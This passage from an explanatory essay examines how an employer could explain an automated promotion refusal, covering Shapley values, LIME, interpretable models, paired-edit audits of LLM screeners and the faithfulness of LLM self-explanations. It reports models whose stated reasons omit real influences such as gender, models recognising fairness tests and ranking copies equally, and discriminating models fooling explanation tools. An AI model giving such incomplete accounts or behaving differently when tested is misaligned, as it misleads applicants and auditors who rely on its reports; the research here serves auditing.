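The last of those aims is the hardest to meet, because many true counterfactuals are impossible to act on. Nadia can't undo her gap. She could gain experience, but five more years add only 5 points for someone with her gap. At that rate, she would need 15 more years in total to make up the 15 points she lacks. If the model ignores gaps after a certain time, the most useful thing the company could tell her is the date hers stops counting.

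Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering whether a person can change the factors involved. But an employer that applied this advice too strictly, by leaving out everything an applicant can't change, would omit the statement about the gap. Nadia needs that statement if she wants to argue that the company rejected her for something it shouldn't have counted. Applicants may therefore need different counterfactuals for improving their next application and for making a complaint. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also point out that some groups may be less able than others to act on the explanations they get. Women whose gaps come from maternity leave would be an example.

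### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another popular method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of a person's record, runs the model on each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies closer to the original have more influence on the fit, and the weights in the sum are the explanation.

If an analyst fits such a sum to the four scores in Nadia's table and gives them equal influence, experience gets +10 and the gap gets −15, the same as the Shapley values. But the 40-point applicant differs from Nadia on both factors, so LIME would normally give that record less influence than the others. If it had no influence, the fit would give +5 and −20, the same as removing one factor at a time. In practice the results would fall between these two pairs of values, depending on a setting unrelated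 to Nadia.

LIME can still catch serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which has no connection to either subject. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word happened to be about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. The researchers also acknowledge that if a model behaves irregularly even among records very similar to the person's own, there may be no simple sum that describes it faithfully.

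### What goes wrong with real data

Nadia's table has two factors, and the analyst tried every combination. Real models have many more factors, which tend to vary together. For instance, older applicants usually have more experience, and people who have taken parental leave usually have gaps in their work history.

Merrick and Taly illustrate this with an invented moving company whose model hires only men. The model receives each applicant's sex and lifting ability but uses only sex. In the company's data, every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it gives equal credit to sex and lifting ability, because the calculation fills in an unknown fact by looking at people who share the known ones, and knowing that someone lifts well is enough to infer that he is a man. An investigator looking for sex discrimination would see lifting ability count as much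 as sex, even though the model doesn't use lifting ability.

The alternative is to fill in unknown facts from the whole data set, regardless of what is already known. In the moving company's case, this correctly gives all the credit to sex. But it also runs the model on unlikely combinations, such as a 23-year-old with 20 years' experience, where its output may be meaningless. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that treating related inputs as independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model.

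For an employer that has to report the criteria its model used, the second version seems the safer choice, because it assigns no credit to an input the model doesn't use. Researchers haven't agreed on this, though. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first version standard. An employer that says only "we used Shapley values" hasn't told Nadia which version it used, and she would need to know that.

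The same software can also explain the same decision differently from one run to the next. An exact calculation for 30 inputs needs over a billion combinations, so programs usually use a sample of them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a loan applicant who was refused. One run attributed the refusal mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Such changes were common across their data sets, even for high-confidence predictions.

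A company explaining one promotion could address this by running the calculation many times and reporting only the factors that consistently rank highest. This would be practical, since in one of Hwang and colleagues' tests, 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or less than ten seconds each. Stable results aren't necessarily right, however. One sampling method in the study varied less between runs but could give results far from the one based on the full data.

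Different methods also disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees objected when methods gave different top factors, ranked them differently or disagreed about whether a factor helped or hurt, but not when only the numbers differed. By that standard the two sets of figures for Nadia agree, because in both, the gap hurt her and mattered more than her experience.

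The researchers then compared six methods on several models. One was a neural network trained on data about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Some of this disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things, as in Nadia's case. But when Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

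An employer could exploit these weaknesses. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can discriminate by race or sex and still get explanations that look harmless from both methods, though LIME is easier to fool. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations produced after the fact can't certify that a model reasons fairly. An investigator should therefore also compare the model's decisions about real people, because an employer can't disguise those without changing them.

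Later research hasn't produced a method that works everywhere. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, SHAP and removing factors on 32 data sets. The quality of the explanations depended mainly on the data, and models that predicted well didn't necessarily get good explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Employers would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

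*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP can give different explanations for models of different types, even when they make the same predictions. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model. The company could therefore replace its model with an equally accurate one, reject Nadia again and give her a different reason.

Better attributions also may not help the people who use them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made the reviewers more accurate, though seeing an explanation made them more confident. The study covered fraud checks rather than promotions, but its result gives little reason to spend months choosing a formula.

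### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should avoid these problems by making important decisions with models simple enough for people to read, such as a short list of rules or a sum with few terms.

Part of Rudin's case is that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the model it explains. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the company could use it in place of the original, so an explanation that is needed alongside the original must be wrong in some cases. One that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten. Even when it matches, it may reach the same result using different factors. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica, which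 fitted its own simple model to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She thinks COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, rather than race itself.

This argument is strong against LIME, which fits this kind of imitation, but weaker against counterfactuals. "Without the gap, Nadia would have scored 55" is an output of the original model, so it is exact, although it covers only a tiny part of what the model does.

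She also gives practical reasons to use readable models. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their record. A readable model with few inputs gives people fewer chances to make such errors. It also helps people combine the score with what else they know. A judge who could read COMPAS would see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Similarly, a manager who could see a deduction for career gaps might notice that Nadia's gap was parental leave and disregard it.

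Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Lundberg and Lee had written the year before that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets, and that growing amounts of data make them more attractive. Rudin says the difference is often insignificant for structured data with meaningful inputs, and that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms they compared differed by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to read the results and correct the data.

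Much of this evidence comes from fields where Rudin has worked, and it doesn't prove that a simple model will do as well everywhere. But promotion records resemble her favourable cases, since they consist of a limited number of facts with obvious meanings. An employer can also test whether a simple model does as well on its own data by building both kinds of model and comparing them. Both are likely to pick up any prejudice in past promotions, but in the simple model everyone could see the deduction for the gap.

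Rudin limits her claim mainly to structured data and accepts that deep learning, the technique behind language models, has brought major gains in fields such as computer vision. Her claim therefore applies less clearly to a reference letter, which is not a list of facts with obvious meanings. Attribution methods don't solve the problem of explaining a complex model here, because they do worse on text than on tables. When Krishna and colleagues applied them to a program that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words.

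Rudin would answer that people can turn text into structured data. The New York records included free-text trouble tickets, and the most accurate models her team found were still simple. A company could also have someone read each file and record how many projects the applicant has led. But that person has to know in advance what to look for, and a reference describing how Nadia calmed a furious client may not fit any column.

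The company might ask a language model to fill in the columns. Nadia could check an entry such as "projects led: 2" against her file, but not one such as "leadership potential: 3 out of 5". If the leadership column carries most of the weight, being able to read the rest of the scoring model won't help her much.

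## Testing a language model by changing the file it reads

When a language model rates Nadia's leadership potential or recommends against promoting her, her employer needs to find out which parts of her file affected the answer. The methods for explaining scoring models are of limited help, so the remaining option is to change one fact in the file, run both versions many times, and compare the answers.

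### Why the methods for scoring models transfer badly

Shapley values need a fixed list of inputs, and Nadia's file doesn't have one. An analyst could treat each word, sentence or document as an input, and these choices would produce different explanations.

Suppose the analyst chooses words as the features. Nadia's career gap is the time between a job that ended in March 2023 and one that began in June 2024, so a feature attribution method might assign some of the gap's effect to "2023", some to "June" and the rest to words scattered across the file. Nadia can't dispute any of these words as a reason. Deleting "June" would leave an incomplete date without removing the gap. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) also note in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* that attributions often need extra assumptions before anyone can read them as causes.

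The wording of the file also matters. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates and wrote each one's résumé in five ways, including bullet points, paragraphs and more polished prose. A program checked that the facts stayed the same. Six small open models then scored every résumé separately. Changing the presentation changed the result of 28.5% to 45.6% of the comparisons between two candidates, depending on the model. Part of this may be chance, since the paper doesn't report how much the scores differ when the same résumé is scored twice. Larger models may also do better.

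Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured how much results vary by chance on current models. They used the models to score 572 CVs for 11 jobs seven times each, changing nothing between runs, and identified the five candidates with the highest average score for each job. In a typical run with GPT-6 Luna, 29.6% of those candidates missed the top five. With the more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol, 18.3% did. Ties at the cut-off caused some of these misses. Simple verdicts of fit or not fit were more consistent. Luna departed from its usual verdict on a CV in 5.6% of runs, and Sol did so in 1.7%.

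An employer can't always turn off the randomness. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and both models accept only the default temperature when reasoning is turned on. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

Vendors also replace their models, and the replacement may treat people differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests 14 models, each on more than 24,000 paired job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants over Black ones by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no gap or a preference of up to 3.01 points for Black applicants. Switching to another current model can also change the outcome. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés.

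An employer that rents a model from a vendor sends the model a file and gets text back. The employer can't inspect the model's weights, so it can't use any method that needs them.

### Changing one fact at a time

The employer can still control what the model reads. Before testing it, the employer has to recreate the conditions of the original decision, with the same model version, instructions and settings, and the documents in the same order. If the employer kept no record of these, or the vendor has withdrawn that version, the employer can only test a different system from the one that rejected Nadia.

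Next the company makes a second file that differs in one fact. *Beyond the Name* (2026) turns 20 base résumés into 620 variants and keeps all the text before the edited section identical. A career gap is harder to edit without changing something else. Filling Nadia's 14-month gap with work gives her more than eight years' experience. Moving her earlier jobs forward by 14 months keeps her experience the same but makes her career start later. Removing all the dates hides the gap, but also hides how recent her experience is. The company could try two of these edits. If they give similar results, the gap is probably responsible.

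The test also needs a control, meaning an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a different hobby. Laya, one of the models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, always gives the same answer to the same CV. When the researchers added the line "Gender: Female", 15.7% of the shortlisted candidates dropped out of the top five. Adding "Gender: Male" instead removed 17.6%, so Laya was reacting to the extra line. Without that second result, an auditor might have called the first sex discrimination. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), an audit with 154 job postings, had already found that formatting edits can shift rankings about as much as a change of name.

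The model should read each version of the file in a separate request. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models four copies of the same application in one request, under names that suggested different races. The models ranked the copies equal every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. An employer that puts both versions of Nadia's file into one request would therefore learn little about how the model treats her file in ordinary use.

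The last step is to repeat the runs. Suppose the company runs each version 200 times:

| | Runs | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the gap | 200 | 96 | 48% |
| Without the gap | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The difference is 12 percentage points. To see how far chance could have affected it, the analyst calculates a 95% interval:

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) = 0.12 ± 0.097

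The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the company repeated the whole test. Adding and subtracting 1.96 times the standard error from the measured difference gives an interval that would include the true difference in about 95% of such tests. Here the interval runs from about 2 to 22 points, so the gap very probably lowers Nadia's chances, but the effect could be small or large.

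About 750 runs of each version would narrow the margin to 5 points. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues paid per CV, the 400 runs above would cost about 32 cents with GPT-6 Luna and $3.86 with GPT-6.1 Sol. A full personnel file would cost more because it is longer than a CV.

A company that ran each version only once would probably learn nothing or reach a false conclusion. With these probabilities, the two runs would give the same answer half the time. In another 19% of cases, the model would recommend Nadia with the gap and reject her without it, wrongly suggesting that the gap helped her.

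Testing many facts also makes a false positive more likely. If the company tests 20 facts that make no difference, on average one will still produce an interval that excludes zero. Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Why nobody can fully explain her refusal

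The gap partly explains Nadia's refusal, because it lowers her chance of a recommendation. But even with the gap, the model recommends her in 48% of runs. Those runs and the ones that reject her start from the same file, so only the random draw can explain why they end differently. Her record therefore cannot fully explain her refusal, however good the analyst's methods are.

The company also can't tell Nadia that she would have succeeded without the gap. In 100 runs of each version of her file, the model rejects her about 52 times with the gap and 40 times without it. The gap accounts for about 12 of the 52 rejections, and no test can show whether her own rejection was one of them.

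The gap would look decisive if the company had the program always take the most probable answer. Assuming the model gives its verdict first, "No" is more probable with the gap and "Yes" without it, so the program would reject Nadia every time with the gap and recommend her every time without it. The statement "You would have been recommended without the gap" would then be true, even though the gap shifts the model's probabilities by the same 12 points as before. Many other small edits might change the answer just as easily.

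Alternatively, the company could run every file many times and use the share of runs that produce a recommendation as a score. Nadia would get 48%, give or take a few points. Chance would matter much less, but the company would have to choose a pass mark and defend it.

### Whether models prefer the better candidate

Even if the company knows how much the gap counts, it doesn't know whether the model judges candidates well. To test that, researchers make edits for which they know the right answer.

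In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write résumés that met exactly the stated requirements. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added preferred ones, and asked nine models to choose the better of two candidates or decline to choose. The table gives the share of correct choices for five of the models. Where there are two figures, one is for résumés that Claude wrote and the other for résumés that Gemini wrote.

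| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

For the median model, 93% of the errors were failures to choose a candidate, and 7% were choices of the weaker one. Failing to choose is less harmful if a person then looks at the file. The models did worse on real résumés, by nine points on average. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the models erred most in close cases, where an applicant is also most likely to ask for an explanation.

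Real candidates rarely differ so neatly, so other researchers compare a model's scores with what happened to actual applicants. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, did this with about 10,000 candidate–job pairs. They measured how often a successful candidate, such as one who got an interview or an offer, scored higher than an unsuccessful one. The rate was 74% to 77% for general-purpose models and 85% for a specialised product made by Eightfold, the researchers' employer. Guessing would give 50%. The test also measures agreement with recruiters, who may themselves have held career gaps against people.

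On a public dataset that labels candidates as fit or unfit for a job, Ul Haq and colleagues got only about 65% from GPT-6 Luna and 64% from GPT-6.1 Sol by the same measure. Since these are newer models, the low figures may reflect unreliable labels or a harder task. An employer therefore needs to ask who decided the right answers before relying on a single accuracy figure from a vendor.

### How much each qualification counts

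Hoffmann and colleagues, who work at the freelance marketplace Malt, measured how much each qualification affected the scores Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to software developers. They built 10,800 developer profiles from every combination of a set of attributes, such as skills, experience, daily rate and reputation on the platform. They paired each profile with 16 projects, and the model scored each of the 172,800 pairs out of 10 three times. Because every attribute varied independently, the researchers could calculate its average effect directly from the scores.

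The model took off 2.25 points when a freelancer had too little experience, 1.2 for having no reputation on the platform, and 0.7 for having skills far from those the project needed. It also took off points for charging less than the client had offered, which few clients would list as a criterion. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made almost no difference on average.

A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and only 2.48% of the pairs got different scores in different runs. In this setting the language model behaved much like a readable scoring model, which suggests the client could have used one instead. But the profiles were essentially tables written out as text, unlike Nadia's personnel file, which includes appraisals and a reference. The weights also changed when Hoffmann and colleagues asked for a ranking instead of scores, with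 skills and sociodemographic traits counting for more.

### Whether a system is ready for use

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) looked more closely at how an employer asks the question. The researchers created 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by removing and adding qualifications, then ran each one 20 times through four models whose weights are public. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average of 72.0 out of 100. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, the average fell to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. A paired test that compared only the verdicts would have found no effect. If a system produces scores, the company should compare those too.

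Scores from different models aren't interchangeable, though. The cutoff score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a candidate with 60 points would usually make MiniMax-M3's shortlist but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

The researchers also asked the models to mark each qualification as present or absent, much as a language model would if it filled in the columns for a scoring model. All four reliably detected added qualifications. When a required qualification was missing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected this 87% of the time and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. A scoring model that anyone can read would be of little use if its entries were that unreliable.

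Models make other errors when they compare candidates directly. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran instead found a small advantage for candidates at the top of a list, so an employer has to test its own system in both orders rather than correct for order with a general rule.

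Roy and colleagues found no consistent difference between surnames linked to disadvantaged castes and others, but they did find striking individual cases. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. However, the researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some large differences will arise by chance among thousands of scores. To show that the name caused the gap, someone would have to run both versions repeatedly, as in Nadia's case.

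Changing the model, its instructions or the screening rules can alter the results, so Roy and colleagues treat readiness as a property of a particular configuration. If an employer passes an audit in March and accepts the vendor's new model in April, it needs another audit.

### What the tests can't show

Nadia's employer can't learn from these audits what to expect from a career gap, because none of the four that tested qualifications or names in detail varied gaps. *BiasLab* (2026) comes closest, asking ten models whether a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without. All ten lean towards yes. But a model can give that answer and still recommend people with gaps less often, so the employer has to test the effect of a gap in actual files.

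A test shows only the effects of the details someone thought to change. The company might test the gap, the number of projects and the appraisal score, and miss a phrase in the reference that matters more than all three. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines a factor that few employers would have thought to test, by replacing the summary at the top of each résumé with one written by AI and leaving the rest unchanged.

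Facts can also matter only in combination. The gap might count against Nadia only because her file lists few projects. Testing every combination of ten facts, each in two versions, would require 1,024 files, or 204,800 runs at 200 runs per file. That is feasible, since Hoffmann and colleagues did more than 500,000, but it would test only the ten facts on the list.

Testing one company's system also doesn't show what will happen to Nadia elsewhere. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares ten models before and after the additional training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. After that training, the share of applicants every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. So Nadia's next employer may use a different model and still give her the same answer.

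The company also can't tell from the 12-point difference how the model gets from the gap to a lower chance of "Yes". The model might treat the gap as a lack of commitment, discount the experience before it, or associate it with having had a child. The last would matter a great deal in a discrimination case. The company could add a line saying that Nadia spent the 14 months studying, and see whether the penalty disappears. If it did, the model would be reacting to more than the length of the gap, but the company still wouldn't know what the model had associated with the gap in the original file.

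## Checking the reasons a language model gives

Testing Nadia's file one fact at a time takes hundreds of runs and a list of facts to try. Asking the model why it rejected her is much easier, but its answer is newly written text, and nothing ensures that the answer includes what made "No" more likely.

Training doesn't obviously make up for this. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that a model's initial training on text rewards only knowledge of the outside world. The usual later stages of training never reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate session.

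### Incomplete and unsound explanations

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two flaws in a model's explanation of its answer. The explanation is *incomplete* if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites a factor that had no influence.

Suppose the model writes that Nadia has no experience managing a budget. The company adds a sentence to her file saying that she has managed one in her current job, leaves the career gap in place, and runs the new version 200 times. The table shows the result next to that of the earlier test of the gap.

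| Version of Nadia's file | Recommendations in 200 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 48% |
| With budget experience added | 98 | 49% |
| Without the career gap | 120 | 60% |

Her chances are one percentage point higher with budget experience, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +11, so chance could easily account for the difference. The gap very probably lowered her chances, but it does not appear in any of the model's explanations in the 104 runs that end in rejection. The model's explanation is therefore incomplete, and it also appears to be unsound.

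The first finding is firmer than the second. One real influence missing from the explanation is enough to prove it incomplete. To prove it unsound, the company would have to show that budget experience has no effect, and 200 runs can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the gap's. About 2,100 runs of each version would narrow the margin of error to 3 percentage points.

The unsound part could lead Nadia to seek budget work that would barely help her, and the omission hides the one factor she may have grounds to challenge.

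### Supplying what the model says is missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a test like the one on Nadia's budget experience across more than a thousand cases. The "candidates" in the title are possible answers to quiz questions, not job applicants. A model saw a question with four or six possible answers and a short profile of each, and picked one. It then had to name an answer it had ruled out and say what was missing from that profile. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact and asked the question again in a fresh session.

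In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. The sentence was false, but the test only checks whether the absence of such a fact had mattered. For the same reason, the company can add budget experience that Nadia doesn't have.

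As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. In the film example, this sentence was about a season of Chilean football, and the model kept its original answer. Rastogi also added each of the two sentences separately to the profile of an answer the model had never mentioned. The models always output the most probable token, and when Rastogi repeated the unedited questions, none of the 1,264 answers changed.

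The study used six open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, in three sets of tests. In the first set, three models answered about 380 questions with four options each. In 25 cases, the missing fact moved the model to the edited answer and the irrelevant sentence didn't. The reverse happened in 7 cases. The difference remained statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for twelve comparisons. In the other 350 or so cases, the two sentences had the same effect on whether the model chose the edited answer, so the stated reason seems to have mattered only occasionally.

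Even this result is uncertain. The split was 10 to 6 with three other models, and 32 to 15 with the original three models and six options, but neither was significant after the correction. The study's main comparison put the same two sentences in the profile of an unmentioned answer. It gave a significant result only with six options, and that result depended on a single model.

The strongest effect did not depend on what the sentence said. With six options, the irrelevant sentence moved the model to the answer it had named as ruled out in 36 cases where the same sentence did not move it to the unmentioned answer. The reverse happened in 9 cases. The named answer usually started with a higher probability, so a small disturbance may have been enough to change the choice, though Rastogi couldn't confirm this. If Nadia were the runner-up in a direct comparison, almost any addition to her file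 might win her the job, so the company would again need a control.

About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. A manager can catch this kind of error without running the model, by checking whether Nadia's file already mentions a budget.

Rastogi acknowledges that the study does not establish whether the stated reasons caused the original choices. The sentences with the missing fact also read more naturally in context than the irrelevant ones. Among the pairs whose sentences were closest in how naturally they read, the ratio in the first set fell to 2, which chance could explain. Most of the questions were about dates, parents and film directors, and answering those is very different from judging a team leader.

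A model that switches also makes a second decision, and its reason for that decision may be no better than its first reason. People have a similar weakness. In an experiment that Rastogi cites, researchers handed participants a picture of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the others gave reasons for choosing it.

Rastogi's program for reading the models' answers initially recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses he could check. Without the correction, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four. A company that counts recommendations automatically could make the same error, so its staff should read a sample of the answers.

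### Comparing what models mention with what matters

Rastogi's method starts from the reason the model gives, so it can't find an influence that the model never mentions. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked for both faults. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and usually cited traits or skills, but never mentioned gender.

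To measure this more generally, Matton and colleagues calculate, for every factor in a question, how far the probabilities of the model's answers shift when the factor changes and how often the model's explanations give it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two figures. It is 1 if mentions rise exactly in line with influence, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to cite the factors that matter least.

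On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models, all of which are now old. But both faults appeared in individual answers. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answer more than any other factor, but Claude's explanations never cited it and always cited her vital signs, which had little effect.

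The researchers also found explanations that concealed the effect of safety training. One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The two GPT models almost always declined to choose and gave ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers deleted the information about wealth, which made the question no less ambiguous, both models often chose one of the men. An employer could get a similarly misleading explanation if a model declines to rank two applicants and cites insufficient evidence.

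A single score can mislead an employer choosing between models. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the bias questions, but its omissions hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. An employer would probably prefer a model whose explanations leave out more factors to one whose explanations leave out the applicant's sex. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes didn't help, and sometimes made their explanations less faithful.

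### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues propose dealing with incomplete explanations by changing the decision to fit the explanation. In Nadia's case, a second "helper" model would first list the facts in her file. After the main model gave its verdict and reason, the helper would delete every fact the reason didn't rely on, including the career gap. The main model would then read the shortened file in a new session. The company would use this second verdict, which the gap couldn't influence because it was no longer in the file.

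The researchers first tried the method on multiple-choice questions to which they had added a remark favouring one of the answers. When the remark changed the model's answer, Qwen3.5-9B's explanations acknowledged it about 22% of the time and Gemma-4-12B's 12%, after an adjustment for chance. The method necessarily raises both figures to 100%, because it deletes any remark that the explanation doesn't credit. A better test is the correlation between influence and mention, which rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The conditions were favourable, however, because each question had one planted influence and the researchers had selected questions where it had changed the answer.

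The gains were smaller on 100 questions about social bias with nothing planted in them. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma and from 0.73 to 0.80 for the larger Qwen3.5-27B, but barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B. For all three models, the uncertainty ranges before and after overlapped. The method cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 with Qwen3.5-27B. The number didn't fall with Qwen3.5-9B, because its stated reasons changed from run to run, so the helper kept deleting different facts.

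The method also does nothing about unsound reasons. The model could read Nadia's shortened file and reject her again for lack of budget experience, whether or not that experience makes any difference. Luo and colleagues had some success combining their method with another, in which the model splits a question into parts and answers each in a separate session. With Qwen3.5-27B, the combination reduced the number of unsound factors from 25 to 12.

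An employer would face two further difficulties. First, the helper treats facts as independent, but it can't delete Nadia's gap without also changing the dates of her jobs. Second, what it deletes depends on what the model wrote about each person. If the reason for rejecting Nadia mentions only budgets, her appraisals might not count in her second verdict, while a colleague's would count because his explanation mentions them. The two would then be competing on different criteria. If the company already believes gaps shouldn't count, it would do better to remove them from everyone's file before the first run.

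### Asking what would have changed the answer

The EU's highest court has suggested that a counterfactual may sometimes be enough of an explanation, so a manager might ask the model how the facts would have to differ for it to give the opposite answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested how well seven models answer this question, using tables of two to four facts. In one task, the models used only a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran every possible combination of facts through each model, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked each model for a counterfactual and checked it in a new session.

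On the income task, 97% of these counterfactuals reversed the answer. But the models usually changed much more than necessary. When o3 had to alter the description of a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it described the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms and four bathrooms, in 46% of cases. That answer is correct but doesn't show where the threshold lies. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the counterfactuals on the income task reversed the answer. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

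For Nadia, the first kind of answer might be that the model would have recommended her if she had 20 years' experience and perfect appraisals. The second might be that one more project would have been enough, which may well be false.

The most likely cause of these failures is that the models don't try to predict their own behaviour, or can't. When the researchers explicitly told one model to do so, its success rate on house prices rose only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic can't fully explain the failures, since o3 made no mistakes when it had to work out which of several cases was closest to another. Unstable answers can't either, because when the researchers reworded the question to Llama 3.3 in 50 ways, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time.

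Newer models may do better, though a personnel file is harder than a table with four columns. An employer can test a counterfactual by editing the file as it describes and running the model on the edited version. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found that models' own counterfactuals don't always change their predictions, but it still considers them more useful for understanding a model than asking the model to pick out the important parts of its input. The parts that models picked out largely matched what people would say, but didn't fully reflect how the model decided.

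### Evidence that stated reasons help

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, concluded that such explanations should not be trusted in general, because their faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a more favourable view, although Mayne also led the study of counterfactuals. They argue that many earlier tests could only detect failures. One such test plants a misleading hint and checks whether the model's explanation mentions using it. The most advanced models now tend to ignore such hints, and the AI company Anthropic stopped using this test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

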